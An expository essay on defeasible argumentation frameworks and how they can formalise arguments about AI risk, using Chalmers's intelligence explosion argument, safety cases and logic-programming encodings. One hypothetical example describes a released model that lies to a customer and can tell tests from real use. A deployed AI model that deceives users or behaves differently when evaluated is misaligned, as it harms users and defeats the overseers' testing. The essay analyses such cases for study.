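# Defeasible argumentation frameworks for representing AI risk arguments

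## Why many AI risk arguments hold only until defeated

A defeasible argument gives good reason to accept its conclusion, but further information can undermine it. Defeasible argumentation frameworks are formal systems for recording such arguments and the objections to them, and for working out which of them a reasoner may accept. H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into legal philosophy in the late 1940s, observing that a contract may fail to exist even when the facts satisfy the standard definition of one. Roderick Chisholm brought the word into the theory of knowledge in 1957. Around 1980, as the philosopher John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning*, artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered the concept without knowing the philosophical work. They wanted programs that could presume, until told otherwise, that most things stay as they are when something happens.

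Arguments about the risks of advanced AI are mostly predictions, and prediction is always partly defeasible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, anyone who forecasts has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere with the known ones.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worded a well-known argument so that it explicitly holds only if nothing defeats it. In *The Singularity*, he took up the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of human level or greater, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse.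 His first premise is "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." His second is "If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters)." The third, which he calls the amplification premise, has the same form and leads from AI+ to AI++. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ "before too long". By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, which are both cautious by the standards of earlier forecasters.

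Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People or the machines themselves may not want to build a successor, or may act to prevent one. He thinks motivational defeaters are more likely. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, his conclusion would come close to the empty claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

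Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean an event or a condition in the world. Pollock, like nearly everyone who builds formal systems for defeasible reasoning, uses it to mean a reason that removes or weakens the support an argument gives to its conclusion. News that a nuclear war has begun would be a defeater in Pollock's sense against the unqualified prediction that there will be AI++. It would not defeat Chalmers's own conclusion, which already includes an exception for wars.

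The amplification premise has an argument of its own behind it. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between the two. Each later system AIₙ₊₁ is the work of AIₙ and exceeds its creator by at least δ. Chalmers then needs three steps:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
2. For every n above zero, if AIₙ exists then, absent defeaters, AIₙ₊₁ will exist too.
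3. If the series goes on without end, it reaches AI++.

The conclusion follows by logic and mathematical induction. (To get "soon after" as well, Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.) Almost all the doubt concerns the second step, which assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption of the argument. He claims only a prima facie case for it, so a reader who accepts the argument does so only until there is a good reason against proportionality. Other philosophers also set out AI risk as a short list of premises. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories*, for example, gives a two-premise argument that AI systems threaten humanity, and the dispute is again about the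 premises.

### Validity, monotonicity and three kinds of defeater

An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. A logic is monotonic when adding premises never removes a conclusion. Classical deductive logic is monotonic because if some premises guarantee a conclusion, any larger set that includes them does too. In nonmonotonic logics, a new premise can remove a conclusion.

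Pollock explains the difference in terms of what a reasoner has to give up. Nobody can reasonably deny the conclusion of a deductive argument without also denying one of its premises. But someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white must drop that conclusion on seeing a black swan in Australia, even though all the earlier swans were white.

One hypothetical case can illustrate the three kinds of defeater. A laboratory runs a new model through a thousand test conversations, finds no deception, and concludes that the model will not deceive its users.

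- A rebutting defeater is a reason against the conclusion: a customer's log shows the released model lying about a refund.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason against the inference step: the model can tell a test from real use, so clean tests are poor evidence about real use, although the model may still be honest.
- An undermining defeater is a reason against a premise: the grading software skipped two hundred of the conversations, and several of those contain lies.

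Pollock recognizes only rebutting and undercutting attacks. He takes the starting points of reasoning as given and treats any other premise as the conclusion of an earlier inference, so an objection to such a premise is a rebuttal of that earlier conclusion. Henry Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, divides starting points into axioms, which nobody may attack, and ordinary premises, which anyone may. He therefore needs a third kind of attack, undermining, which targets a premise. His division is more useful for AI risk because hardly any premise in the field has the standing of an axiom.

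Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert tells someone who believes all swans are white that not all of them are. Simon, whom the listener trusts, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's warning isn't about swans, but it removes the reason Herbert gave the listener to give up that belief.

Chalmers is unusual in writing the exceptions into his premises, but arguments in this field normally have known objections. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises each argument in a few lines and follows it with one to three counterarguments, for a total of twenty counterarguments. The first argument concerns highly competent AI agents with goals at odds with human welfare, and the second treats AI as a new species that would dominate humans as humans dominate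 other animals. In two more, people lose control, either because machines make better decisions or because events move too fast. The rest concern humans who use AI for ends that others would find catastrophic, dangerous technologies that AI helps to develop, systems whose workings nobody understands, fiercer competition, the size of AI's effects, and expert opinion.

Several of the counterarguments clearly fit one of the three kinds. The second-species argument rests on the premise that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities. One counterargument undermines this premise by suggesting that human dominance may owe more to culture and artifacts, which store what individuals learn, than to the cognitive abilities of individual humans. The argument from expert opinion rests on surveys in which the median members of several expert groups often give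 human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of something like 0.4% to 5%. AI Impacts replies that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. This reply is an undercutting defeater because it challenges the step from the forecasts to the actual risk, without disputing the survey figures or giving a reason to think the risk is lower. Other entries are harder to place. In six of the twenty, the only objection is that some premise or step is unclear, and whether such doubt is enough to defeat an argument depends on who carries the burden of proof.

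### Two demands on a formal system

The AI Impacts list includes counterarguments but no replies to them, and it doesn't indicate which arguments a reader should still accept after considering the objections. Those limits are reasonable for a survey, but a formal system for recording such arguments should include replies and show which arguments remain acceptable.

When a new objection defeats a conclusion, it must be possible to withdraw that conclusion without making the record inconsistent. Suppose the record holds Chalmers's premises in a monotonic logic, with the provisos struck out, and someone adds, on good evidence, that there will never be AI++. The old conclusion remains, so the record now implies both that there will be AI++ and that there will not, and a person has to decide what to delete.

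A program must also be able to run some mechanical check on the written-out argument, meaning a test with a determinate result. For example, it can check whether a conclusion follows from the listed premises, or whether any two arguments in a set attack each other. It cannot use such a check to find out whether returns to intelligence really diminish.

An argument format can easily accept new objections or support computation if it doesn't have to do both. Anyone can add an objection to a prose list without contradiction, but a program can't compute anything from the list. A program can verify every line of a formal deductive proof, but no later discovery can overturn its conclusion while the premises stand.

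### The amplification example

To compare formal systems it helps to put the same small dispute into each of them. The one below has four arguments.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A (amplification) | AI+ would design better AI than humans can, so AI++ follows soon | none |
| D (diminishing returns) | Each gain in intelligence brings a smaller gain in design ability | A |
| P (proportionality) | Gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability | D |
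| C (complexity brake) | Further progress in understanding intelligence grows ever harder | P |

A is Chalmers's amplification premise with Good's reasoning behind it. Chalmers also raises D, as an objection to his own argument. He lists it under "structural obstacles", ways in which the capacity for ever better design might be missing in the first place, rather than among his defeaters, and calls it perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. In his illustration, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve in this way total less than 22% however many generations follow, whereas a steady 10% per generation passes a hundredfold increase at the forty-ninth.

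The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised much the same objection in one of 26 commentaries on the paper, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already require every step to be at least δ, so shrinking steps do not make the argument invalid. He granted that one can still doubt whether steps of that size will continue. This is right, and it shows that D attacks the second step of the induction.

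P is Chalmers's answer to D. He argues that a 10% gain would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10% in the next generation. He points to Alan Turing, who differed only modestly in ability from an average human but designed a computer, while the average human designs nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because it is a single comparison between two humans and the thesis has to hold over a long run of machines. Chalmers does reduce what he has to show somewhat by noting that proportionality need only hold within some class of systems and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. In the reply, he regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis, and suggested that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it.

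C comes from "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, their "complexity brake" means that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) applies this to the brain, whose neural structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. Allen and Greaves were attacking the futurist Ray Kurzweil's timetable, not Chalmers's thesis. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), the essay extends the brake from brain science to AI research, but gives too little support for its claims about the pace of progress for a reader to evaluate them. Using C against P therefore requires a small step that Allen and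 Greaves did not take, which is to argue that if the problem gets harder faster than the designers get better, a proportionate gain in intelligence will not produce a proportionate gain in design.

Better evidence for D and C came later. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects the same of AI that improves AI, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who works on it. But the semiconductor figures also partly support the other side. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry added people and money, and a large population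 of AI+ researchers would increase effort in the same way.

The example simplifies a longer debate. Its four arguments appear together in *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on machine-readable maps of the dispute, alongside objections about motives and resources that the example leaves out. The example also omits the rebuttal that Kurzweil (2011) published in *Kurzweil responds* within days of Allen and Greaves's essay. It uses P, the proportionality thesis, only to attack D, but Chalmers also uses it to support A.

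Even the direction of the attacks is partly a choice. The commentary notes that Chalmers could treat the complexity brake as another case of diminishing returns, in which case P and C would attack each other. The table shows a single chain in which C attacks P, P attacks D, and D attacks A. Whether a reasoner may accept A then depends on each formal system's rule for accepting arguments.

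## Keeping deductive logic and moving doubt into the premises

Deductivists hold that a good argument, once someone has written it out in full, is deductively valid, and that any remaining doubt concerns its premises. A deductivist who wanted to record A, the amplification argument, would not look for a new logic. She would find the assumption that A leaves unstated, add it as a premise, and use classical logic. The reasoning behind this policy is short:

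1. Adding a premise such as "nothing blocks the step" makes any defeasible argument valid.
2. The added premise shows readers what the argument assumes.
3. Theorem provers, the programs that search for proofs and check them, are mature for classical logic.
4. So defeasible arguments need no special logic.

### Switching premises on and off

The most practical argument for this approach comes from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and a real one typically runs to thousands of pages. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, cites a review of three industrial safety cases that found logical fallacies in all three. The two reviewers of each case differed considerably in the flaws they noticed. Rushby wants machines to remove "logic doubt" (whether the conclusion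 follows) so that people can concentrate on "epistemic doubt" (whether the premises are accurate and complete). He adds that most tools for defeasible reasoning only extend propositional logic, which treats whole sentences as units, while modern verification systems use much more powerful logics.

He replaces every premise *p* with the conditional ¬d → *p*, where d is a "defeater predicate" specific to that premise. While d is false, the prover can use *p* as before. A reviewer who doubts *p* sets d to true, which disables the premise because the conditional is then true whether or not *p* is.

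Rushby demonstrates this in PVS, a verification system, on a small safety case for a control system with three hazards. PVS first proves the system safe from the premises that the developers have handled each hazard and that there are no others. Reviewers then worry that two of the hazards might occur together. The developers add the joint occurrence as a fourth hazard, with a premise that handling each hazard separately is enough to handle both at once, and the proof succeeds. When the reviewers doubt that premise and switch on its defeater, the proof fails. The developers add evidence that the same protection worked on a similar system, which restores the proof until the reviewers doubt the similarity and disable that premise too. Finally, the developers argue that two independent but imperfect lines of justification are sufficient together. The reviewers accept this and replace the two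 defeaters' settings with a constraint that the defeaters are not both true. PVS then proves safety again, but the proof depends on that constraint, which comes from the reviewers' own judgement.

Rushby thinks special logics are unnecessary and even undesirable for safety cases. If two pieces of evidence conflict, he wants people to notice the conflict, resolve it and then reason with classical logic, rather than let a built-in preference rule resolve it for them. But he accepts that argumentation methods may suit a case still under development, and he associates them with subjects such as ethics, where participants disagree and there may be no single correct conclusion. The dispute about amplification is much closer to these situations than to a safety case for a finished control system.

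### The amplification argument in classical logic

Let *Blocked* mean that something stops the step from AI+ to AI++, whether a war, a lack of motive or diminishing returns. A then has three premises:

- AI+ ∧ ¬Blocked → AI++
- AI+
- ¬Blocked

AI++ follows, and any theorem prover can confirm it. Now suppose someone adds D, the argument from diminishing returns, and the premise that D implies Blocked. The premises then entail both Blocked and ¬Blocked, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Blocked entails "Blocked or X" for any sentence X, and ¬Blocked rules out the first alternative, so X follows. The prover can still prove AI++, but it can also prove the negation of AI++ or any unrelated claim, so its proof no longer gives any reason to accept AI++.

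Deleting either ¬Blocked or D would restore consistency, and classical logic has no rule for choosing between them. The obvious choice is to delete ¬Blocked, after which AI++ no longer follows. A person has to make this choice outside the logic, and may have to revise it repeatedly. Someone who accepts P, the proportionality thesis, as an answer to D will want to restore ¬Blocked, and if they then accept C, the complexity brake, as an answer to P, they will want to delete it again. Rushby's switches make these edits easier, but a person still has to work out the settings.

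A deductivist could also write the dependencies as premises: A stands if and only if D fails, D stands if and only if P fails, P stands if and only if C fails, and C stands. A classical prover can then derive that A fails. But the premise that C stands assumes that nobody has a good objection to C. When someone raises one, the record becomes inconsistent again and needs another edit.

### Objections to the policy

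Adding a suitable premise can make any argument valid, so validity obtained in this way does not separate good arguments from bad ones. For example, "The laboratory has a new canteen, so there will be AI++ within decades" becomes valid with the premise "if the laboratory has a new canteen, there will be AI++ within decades".

The added premise also does not always show what the argument assumes. If Blocked covers anything that would prevent AI++, the conditional has almost no content. Chalmers's narrower definition of a defeater gives it content, but D would then count against the conditional, so a reader who inspected ¬Blocked would not find D there.

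It is also unclear how anyone could know ¬Blocked, since it covers the motives of machines that do not yet exist and obstacles that nobody has thought of. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij 2009) discusses an example that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used in 1958 to make the underlying point. Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, though he would not be if, say, his parents were aliens. Toulmin held that Harry's birthplace establishes the presumption by itself, and that his parents not being aliens only confirms it by ruling out one exception. If both facts become premises of a single deduction, nobody can use it to conclude that Harry is a British subject before checking his parents' nationality.

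Toulmin thought practical arguments are rarely watertight in the way deductivists want. In another of his examples, someone concludes that Anne has red hair because she is one of Jack's sisters and all of Jack's sisters have red hair. According to Verheij, Toulmin held that these grounds already contain the conclusion only if the speaker can see all the sisters at that moment. Otherwise, Anne may have dyed her hair since someone last checked.

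Deductivists can reply that a premise only has to be plausible, not certain. But someone who finds ¬Blocked plausible still needs a reason, usually that nobody has yet found anything that blocks the step. The inference from this to ¬Blocked is itself defeasible.

Choosing which premise to give up is harder still when the objection is that the conclusion is false. Suppose AI+ has existed for a century and there is still no AI++. The three premises and this observation are jointly inconsistent, and dropping any one of the four restores consistency. From the observation, the conditional and the premise that AI+ exists, a prover can derive that something blocked the step. It can just as easily use the observation, the conditional and ¬Blocked to derive that there was never any AI+. Prakken warns that treating defeasible reasoning as the handling of inconsistency in a deductive logic can lead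 to base-rate fallacies of this kind. Men usually have no beard, but it does not follow that people with beards are usually not men. If a record contains "a man with nothing unusual about him has no beard" and assumes that nothing is unusual, a prover will derive that any bearded person is not a man.

These objections rest on a distinction that Prakken takes from earlier philosophers. Plausible reasoning is deductively valid reasoning from uncertain premises, while defeasible reasoning is deductively invalid but rational reasoning from solid premises. Deductivists rewrite all defeasible reasoning as plausible reasoning. Pollock thought this misdescribed ordinary thinking, since people trust their senses, and assume that what they saw a moment ago is still there, without deducing either from their prior beliefs.

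### Numbered arguments about AI risk

In spite of these objections, philosophers of AI risk often write arguments out as numbered premises, and doing so can be productive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did this for three arguments from the popular media against worrying about AI as a threat to human survival. One of them, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the limits of the people who design, use and regulate AI, including ignorance, carelessness and selfishness. In slightly shortened form it runs:

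1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties can reduce existential risk from AI.
3. Therefore, reducing the relevant frailties can reduce existential risk from AI.
4. There is reason to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
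6. Therefore, there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios.

Each "therefore" follows from the lines before it, so a critic has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues find the doubt mainly in lines 1 and 5. They object to line 5 because preventing the relevant frailties may require research on takeover scenarios, to find out which frailties matter. They challenge line 1 with the case of researchers who work separately and do nothing wrong individually, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender can call this lack of coordination a frailty too, but then every harm from any technology counts as frailty, and line 1 is true but uninformative. The triviality objection to deductivism therefore applies to real arguments as well as invented examples.

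Swoboda and colleagues present the Distraction Argument as a single inference. One premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk, including more hype and investment and a focus on future AI in legislation. A linking premise says that if these effects exist, the talk distracts from the harms AI causes today. They doubt the linking premise because attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to another. They also doubt that the talk caused the investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. This second objection targets an inference from correlation to causation, which is part of the unwritten reasoning for accepting the premise about effects. A numbered argument can therefore omit defeasible steps that support its premises.

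A prover would also reject their third reconstruction as it stands. Its premises are that humans will pass several checkpoints before any superintelligence becomes dangerous, and that each will give them an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the risk. The conclusion that humans are able to prevent the threat does not follow, because an opportunity to mitigate it does not guarantee an ability to prevent it.

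### Natural language deductivism

Some safety engineers have made the same practice an explicit standard. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use the term "natural language deductivism" for treating an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof, with premises that are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. They want every reasoning step to be deductive eventually. If the stated claims do not guarantee the conclusion, the engineer adds a side-claim that makes the step deductive and must then support that claim with evidence.

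In one of their examples, a test process is sound because the procedure is sound, the software under test is the real software, and the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is sound. The step is valid only with a side-claim that nothing else makes the process unsound. Engineers who cannot yet supply a proper side-claim may insert one that amounts to "something missing here". This placeholder is as trivial as the canteen premise, but it is useful because nobody can mistake it for a finding, and it stays in the record as an unsupported claim.

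Doubt also remains at the bottom of the argument, where evidence meets a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well evidence *e* separates a claim *c* from its negation, and one measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)).

Suppose engineers validated the oracle only against an earlier version of the software, and the requirements have since changed. The old results may be equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound for the new requirements. If they are, the numerator is zero and the evidence has no weight, however extensive the validation was.

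Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the standard to a hypothetical safety case about AI misuse in cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown protocol. These do not entail the seven-day limit without a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay. Anyone who suspects a delay can challenge that side-claim directly. The evidence for the shutdown protocol is a successful test, which needs a side-claim that the test was representative of real conditions. This second side-claim would be false if staff ignored the protocol under pressure.

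Putting all the doubt into premises also shows how quickly it accumulates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with only seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If the components are independent, overall confidence is 0.993 to the seventh power, or about 0.95. Even if they aren't, the total doubt is at most seven times 0.7%, or 4.9%. Listing the doubts doesn't create them, but a full safety case has many more components, and it would be hard to justify such high confidence in a forecast about future attacks.

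### Attacks as deductions

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020), in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, applied deductive logic to a debate with arguments on both sides, whereas safety engineers build one argument and then test it. They used the part about risk from a map of the ethics of climate engineering (large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming) that Betz and Cacean had prepared for the German research ministry. In that part, several arguments support the claim that climate engineering is morally wrong, and two defend climate engineering by attacking some of those arguments.

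They wrote each argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which helps a person build proofs and checks them. Its higher-order logic can express other logics. For example, a statement about possibility becomes a statement about what is true in some accessible "possible world". Isabelle/HOL also includes provers; Nitpick, a model finder that searches for situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion false; and Sledgehammer, a tool that looks for the smallest set of premises sufficient for a proof.

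Nearly every argument that involved an inference needed an extra premise or logical principle. The argument from sudden termination is that stopping climate engineering abruptly would cause a catastrophe, and it needed the premise that an abrupt stop is possible. Another argument is that institutions may be unable to control risky technology over long periods. Even after the two researchers added a premise linking loss of control to possible catastrophe, Nitpick found a counterexample, because the premises established only that a catastrophe was possibly possible. The proof also needed a principle of modal logic under which whatever is possibly possible is possible.

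They then treated each link in the map as an argument that needed its own proof. They defined one argument as attacking another if its conclusion is inconsistent with the other's premises. When they added no premises, Nitpick found a countermodel to every link they tested. The table lists the added premises that made the links valid.

| Link | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| Sudden termination, or loss of control, supports "climate engineering is wrong" | If climate engineering may be catastrophic, it is wrong |
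| "Climate engineering is irreversible" and "irreversible interventions are wrong" jointly support the same claim | If every act of climate engineering is wrong, deploying it is wrong |
| Unpredictable side-effects support the same claim | If every act of climate engineering is wrong, deploying it is wrong |
| "Mitigation is irreversible too, with unforeseen side-effects" attacks the arguments from irreversibility and from side-effects | Mitigation is not wrong |
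| "All interventions have unpredictable side-effects" attacks the argument from side-effects | Mitigation is not wrong |

All the attacks needed the premise that mitigation (preventing climate change, for instance by cutting emissions) is acceptable. Without it, the claims that irreversible interventions are wrong and that mitigation is irreversible do not conflict, and together they imply that mitigation is wrong. Most participants in the debate surely accept the premise, but the map did not state it, and someone who opposed all large interventions could reject all of these attacks.

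Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also changed the argument map. In the original, the point that mitigation is irreversible attacks the claim that climate engineering is irreversible. They redirected it to attack the claim that irreversible interventions are wrong. This is clearly better, since the irreversibility of mitigation is no reason to think climate engineering is reversible. They also made these two claims jointly support the conclusion that climate engineering is wrong, whereas in the original one claim supported the other.

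The same test would expose gaps in the amplification example. If the gain in each generation is 10% divided by the square root of the generation's number, the gains keep shrinking, as D requires, but intelligence still increases a hundredfold within 600 generations. If the generations are short, that could happen soon. So D contradicts A only with a further premise about how fast the gains shrink.

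Fuenmayor and Benzmüller give practical reasons for treating only the premises as fallible. Isabelle/HOL comes with a classical, monotonic logic, and the logics they expressed in it used its notion of consequence. They say that a nonmonotonic logic could also be expressed there, but that this often slows the automated tools, and they wanted to keep the exposition simple. These are good reasons for a software project, but they don't support the view that all good arguments are deductive.

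An earlier study of theirs gives a better reason to look inside arguments. They represented variants of Kurt Gödel's proof of God's existence as networks of abstract nodes and tested the networks for consistency as they added and removed attacks and supports. When they replaced the nodes with formulas, some of the consistency results no longer held. Checking only the abstract network can therefore give the wrong result for the arguments it represents.

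The climate study avoids the contradiction that ruined the encoding of A because it never asserts all the premises together. Each argument is a separate inference from its own premises, so opponents can contradict each other without causing this problem. But the proofs establish only that one argument attacks another under stated assumptions, not which arguments a reader should accept.

Deductivism meets the demand for a mechanical check very well. A prover confirms that a conclusion follows, and when someone suspects that something is missing from an argument, a model finder can produce a specific counterexample. But deductivism doesn't meet the demand that a new objection remove a conclusion without making the record inconsistent. Adding Blocked would have to remove the conclusion AI++ without anyone deleting a premise by hand, and no monotonic logic allows this.

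## Rules with exceptions: nonmonotonic logics

In 1972 the computer scientist Erik Sandewall proposed a kind of rule that classical logic lacks. It lets a reasoner who has inferred one statement infer a second, unless the reasoner can also infer a third. If the reasoner later infers the third, they must withdraw the second, but they don't have to delete a premise. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, list his paper among the first on the subject. Their example of a rule with exceptions is that university professors teach. To apply it to Professor Jones in classical logic, one would first have to establish that she is not an exception. The premise ¬Blocked caused the same problem for A, the amplification argument.

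### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated whatever a reasoner infers by default as a belief that later observations may modify or overturn. A default in his logic has the form

α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

where α is the prerequisite, the βs are the justifications and γ is the conclusion. A reasoner who accepts α may conclude γ as long as each β is consistent with everything the reasoner accepts. Nobody has to give evidence for a justification, which only has to be free of contradiction. A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults.

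This looks circular, because which defaults apply depends on what the reasoner accepts, and what the reasoner accepts depends on which defaults apply. Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of beliefs and then test the guess. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

- contains W,
- contains everything that follows from its members in classical logic, and
- contains γ whenever it contains α, for every default in D whose justifications are each consistent with S.

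An extension in this logic is a set of sentences E for which E = Γ(E). The reasoner guesses E and uses it only to test the defaults' justifications. If the reasoner then derives exactly E from the facts and the defaults that pass, the guess was right.

Suppose AI+ is the only fact and A is written as the default AI+ : ¬Blocked / AI++. If the guess is AI+ and its logical consequences, the justification ¬Blocked is consistent with it, so the default applies and produces AI++. The guess fails because it doesn't contain AI++. A guess with both AI+ and AI++ succeeds. A guess with AI+ and Blocked contains the facts, breaks no default, and has no smaller part that meets the same conditions. It still fails, because nothing in the record supports Blocked and the test yields only AI+. An objection therefore counts in default logic only if something in the record supports it.

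The other three arguments also become defaults. The symbol ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true, so a default with ⊤ as its prerequisite needs no facts to trigger it.

| Argument | Default |
|---|---|
| A (amplification) | AI+ : ¬Blocked / AI++ |
| D (diminishing returns) | ⊤ : ¬Prop / Blocked |
| P (proportionality) | ⊤ : ¬Brake / Prop |
| C (complexity brake) | ⊤ : Brake / Brake |

With A alone, the single extension contains AI++. Adding D puts Blocked into the extension and removes AI++. Adding P removes Blocked and restores AI++. Adding C removes Prop, which restores Blocked and removes AI++ again. In classical logic a person had to delete and restore ¬Blocked at each of these steps. Here every change to the record is an addition, and the record stays consistent.

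### Circumscription

McCarthy's *Circumscription* begins with the conditions for crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always add another condition. McCarthy imagined giving a person the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The person suggests walking half a mile to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. Once the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the person proposes a helicopter, and later objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. McCarthy wanted a formal rule that would let a reasoner conclude that there is no bridge or monster, because nothing in the puzzle requires either.

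His rule assumes that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given what the reasoner knows. In the notation that Brewka and colleagues use, with different letters, the circumscription of a property Q in a theory T(Q) is

T(Q) ∧ ¬∃q (T(q) ∧ q < Q)

where q < Q means that Q applies to everything q applies to and to something else besides. The formula adds to the theory the claim that no smaller property would satisfy it. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, mostly applied the method to abnormality. Each rule then carries a proviso that nothing is abnormal in the relevant respect, and a conclusion holds if it is true in every minimal model, meaning every situation that fits the premises with as little abnormality as possible.

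For the amplification example, A becomes AI+ ∧ ¬Ab_A → AI++, where Ab_A means that A's rule meets an exception. In the minimal models Ab_A is false, so AI++ follows. (The modeller has to let the truth of AI++ vary during the comparison. Otherwise a situation with an exception and no AI++ would also count as minimal, because there would be nothing comparable with less abnormality.)

The encoding can give the wrong result when the objections are rules too. Let D be ¬Ab_D → Ab_A, so that diminishing returns create an exception to A unless D itself meets one, and let P be ¬Ab_P → Ab_D. P defends A against D, so AI++ should follow from the three together, but it doesn't, because there are two kinds of minimal model. In one, only D meets an exception, and AI++ is true. In the other, both A and P meet exceptions, and AI++ can be false. The second kind contains more exceptions but still counts as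 minimal, since removing either of them would force a different one. In classical logic, a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive, so "if D meets no exception, A does" also means "if A meets no exception, D does", and the encoding loses the direction of the attack.

Prakken (2018), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Argumentation*, gives a well-known example of the same fault. Birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and anything observed to be a penguin normally is one. An observer reports that Tweety is a penguin. One would expect to conclude that Tweety cannot fly, but circumscription also allows a minimal model in which the observation was wrong and Tweety is an ordinary bird. According to Prakken, some researchers blame the classical conditional, while others want to refine the choice of minimal models. One such refinement minimises some kinds of abnormality before others. Minimising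 Ab_P, then Ab_D, then Ab_A restores AI++, but the modeller has to know which arguments attack which to choose that order.

### Logic programs and negation as failure

In a logic program, "not p" is true when the program gives no way to derive p. Programmers call this negation as failure. The amplification dispute fits in six lines, in which ":-" means "if":

```
aiplus.
aipp :- aiplus, not blocked.
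blocked :- dimin.
dimin :- not prop.
prop :- not brake.
brake :- not prop.
```

The last two lines let P and C attack each other, as Chalmers could insist they do. An ordinary Prolog system would run forever on them, because to derive prop it has to check brake, and to derive brake it has to check prop. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz solved this problem in 1988 with stable models, which use guessing and testing much as Reiter's extensions do. We first guess a set of atoms, the program's basic statements. To test it, we delete every rule that contains "not" in front of an atom in the set, then delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The set is a stable model if the resulting rules derive exactly the atoms in it.

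The set containing aiplus, prop and aipp is stable. It removes the rules for dimin and brake, because both contain "not prop", and the remaining rules give back the same three atoms. The set containing aiplus, brake, dimin and blocked is also stable, because it removes the rules for aipp and prop, and the remaining rules give back the same four atoms. There are no other stable models, since a set with both prop and brake would remove the rules for both, and a set with neither would produce both. A cautious reasoner accepts only what every stable model contains, so it accepts neither aipp, which is only in the first model, nor blocked, which is only in the second.

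Deleting the last rule leaves no way to derive brake, so the only stable model contains prop and aipp but not dimin or blocked. If the last rule is instead replaced with the fact "brake.", the program represents the original chain, and its only stable model contains blocked.

Each of these rules corresponds to a default. The second line, for example, is aiplus : ¬blocked / aipp. The stable models correspond to the extensions of the resulting default theory, and they also have a counterpart in the attack graphs of abstract argumentation. Tools such as s(CASP) can answer queries about such programs.

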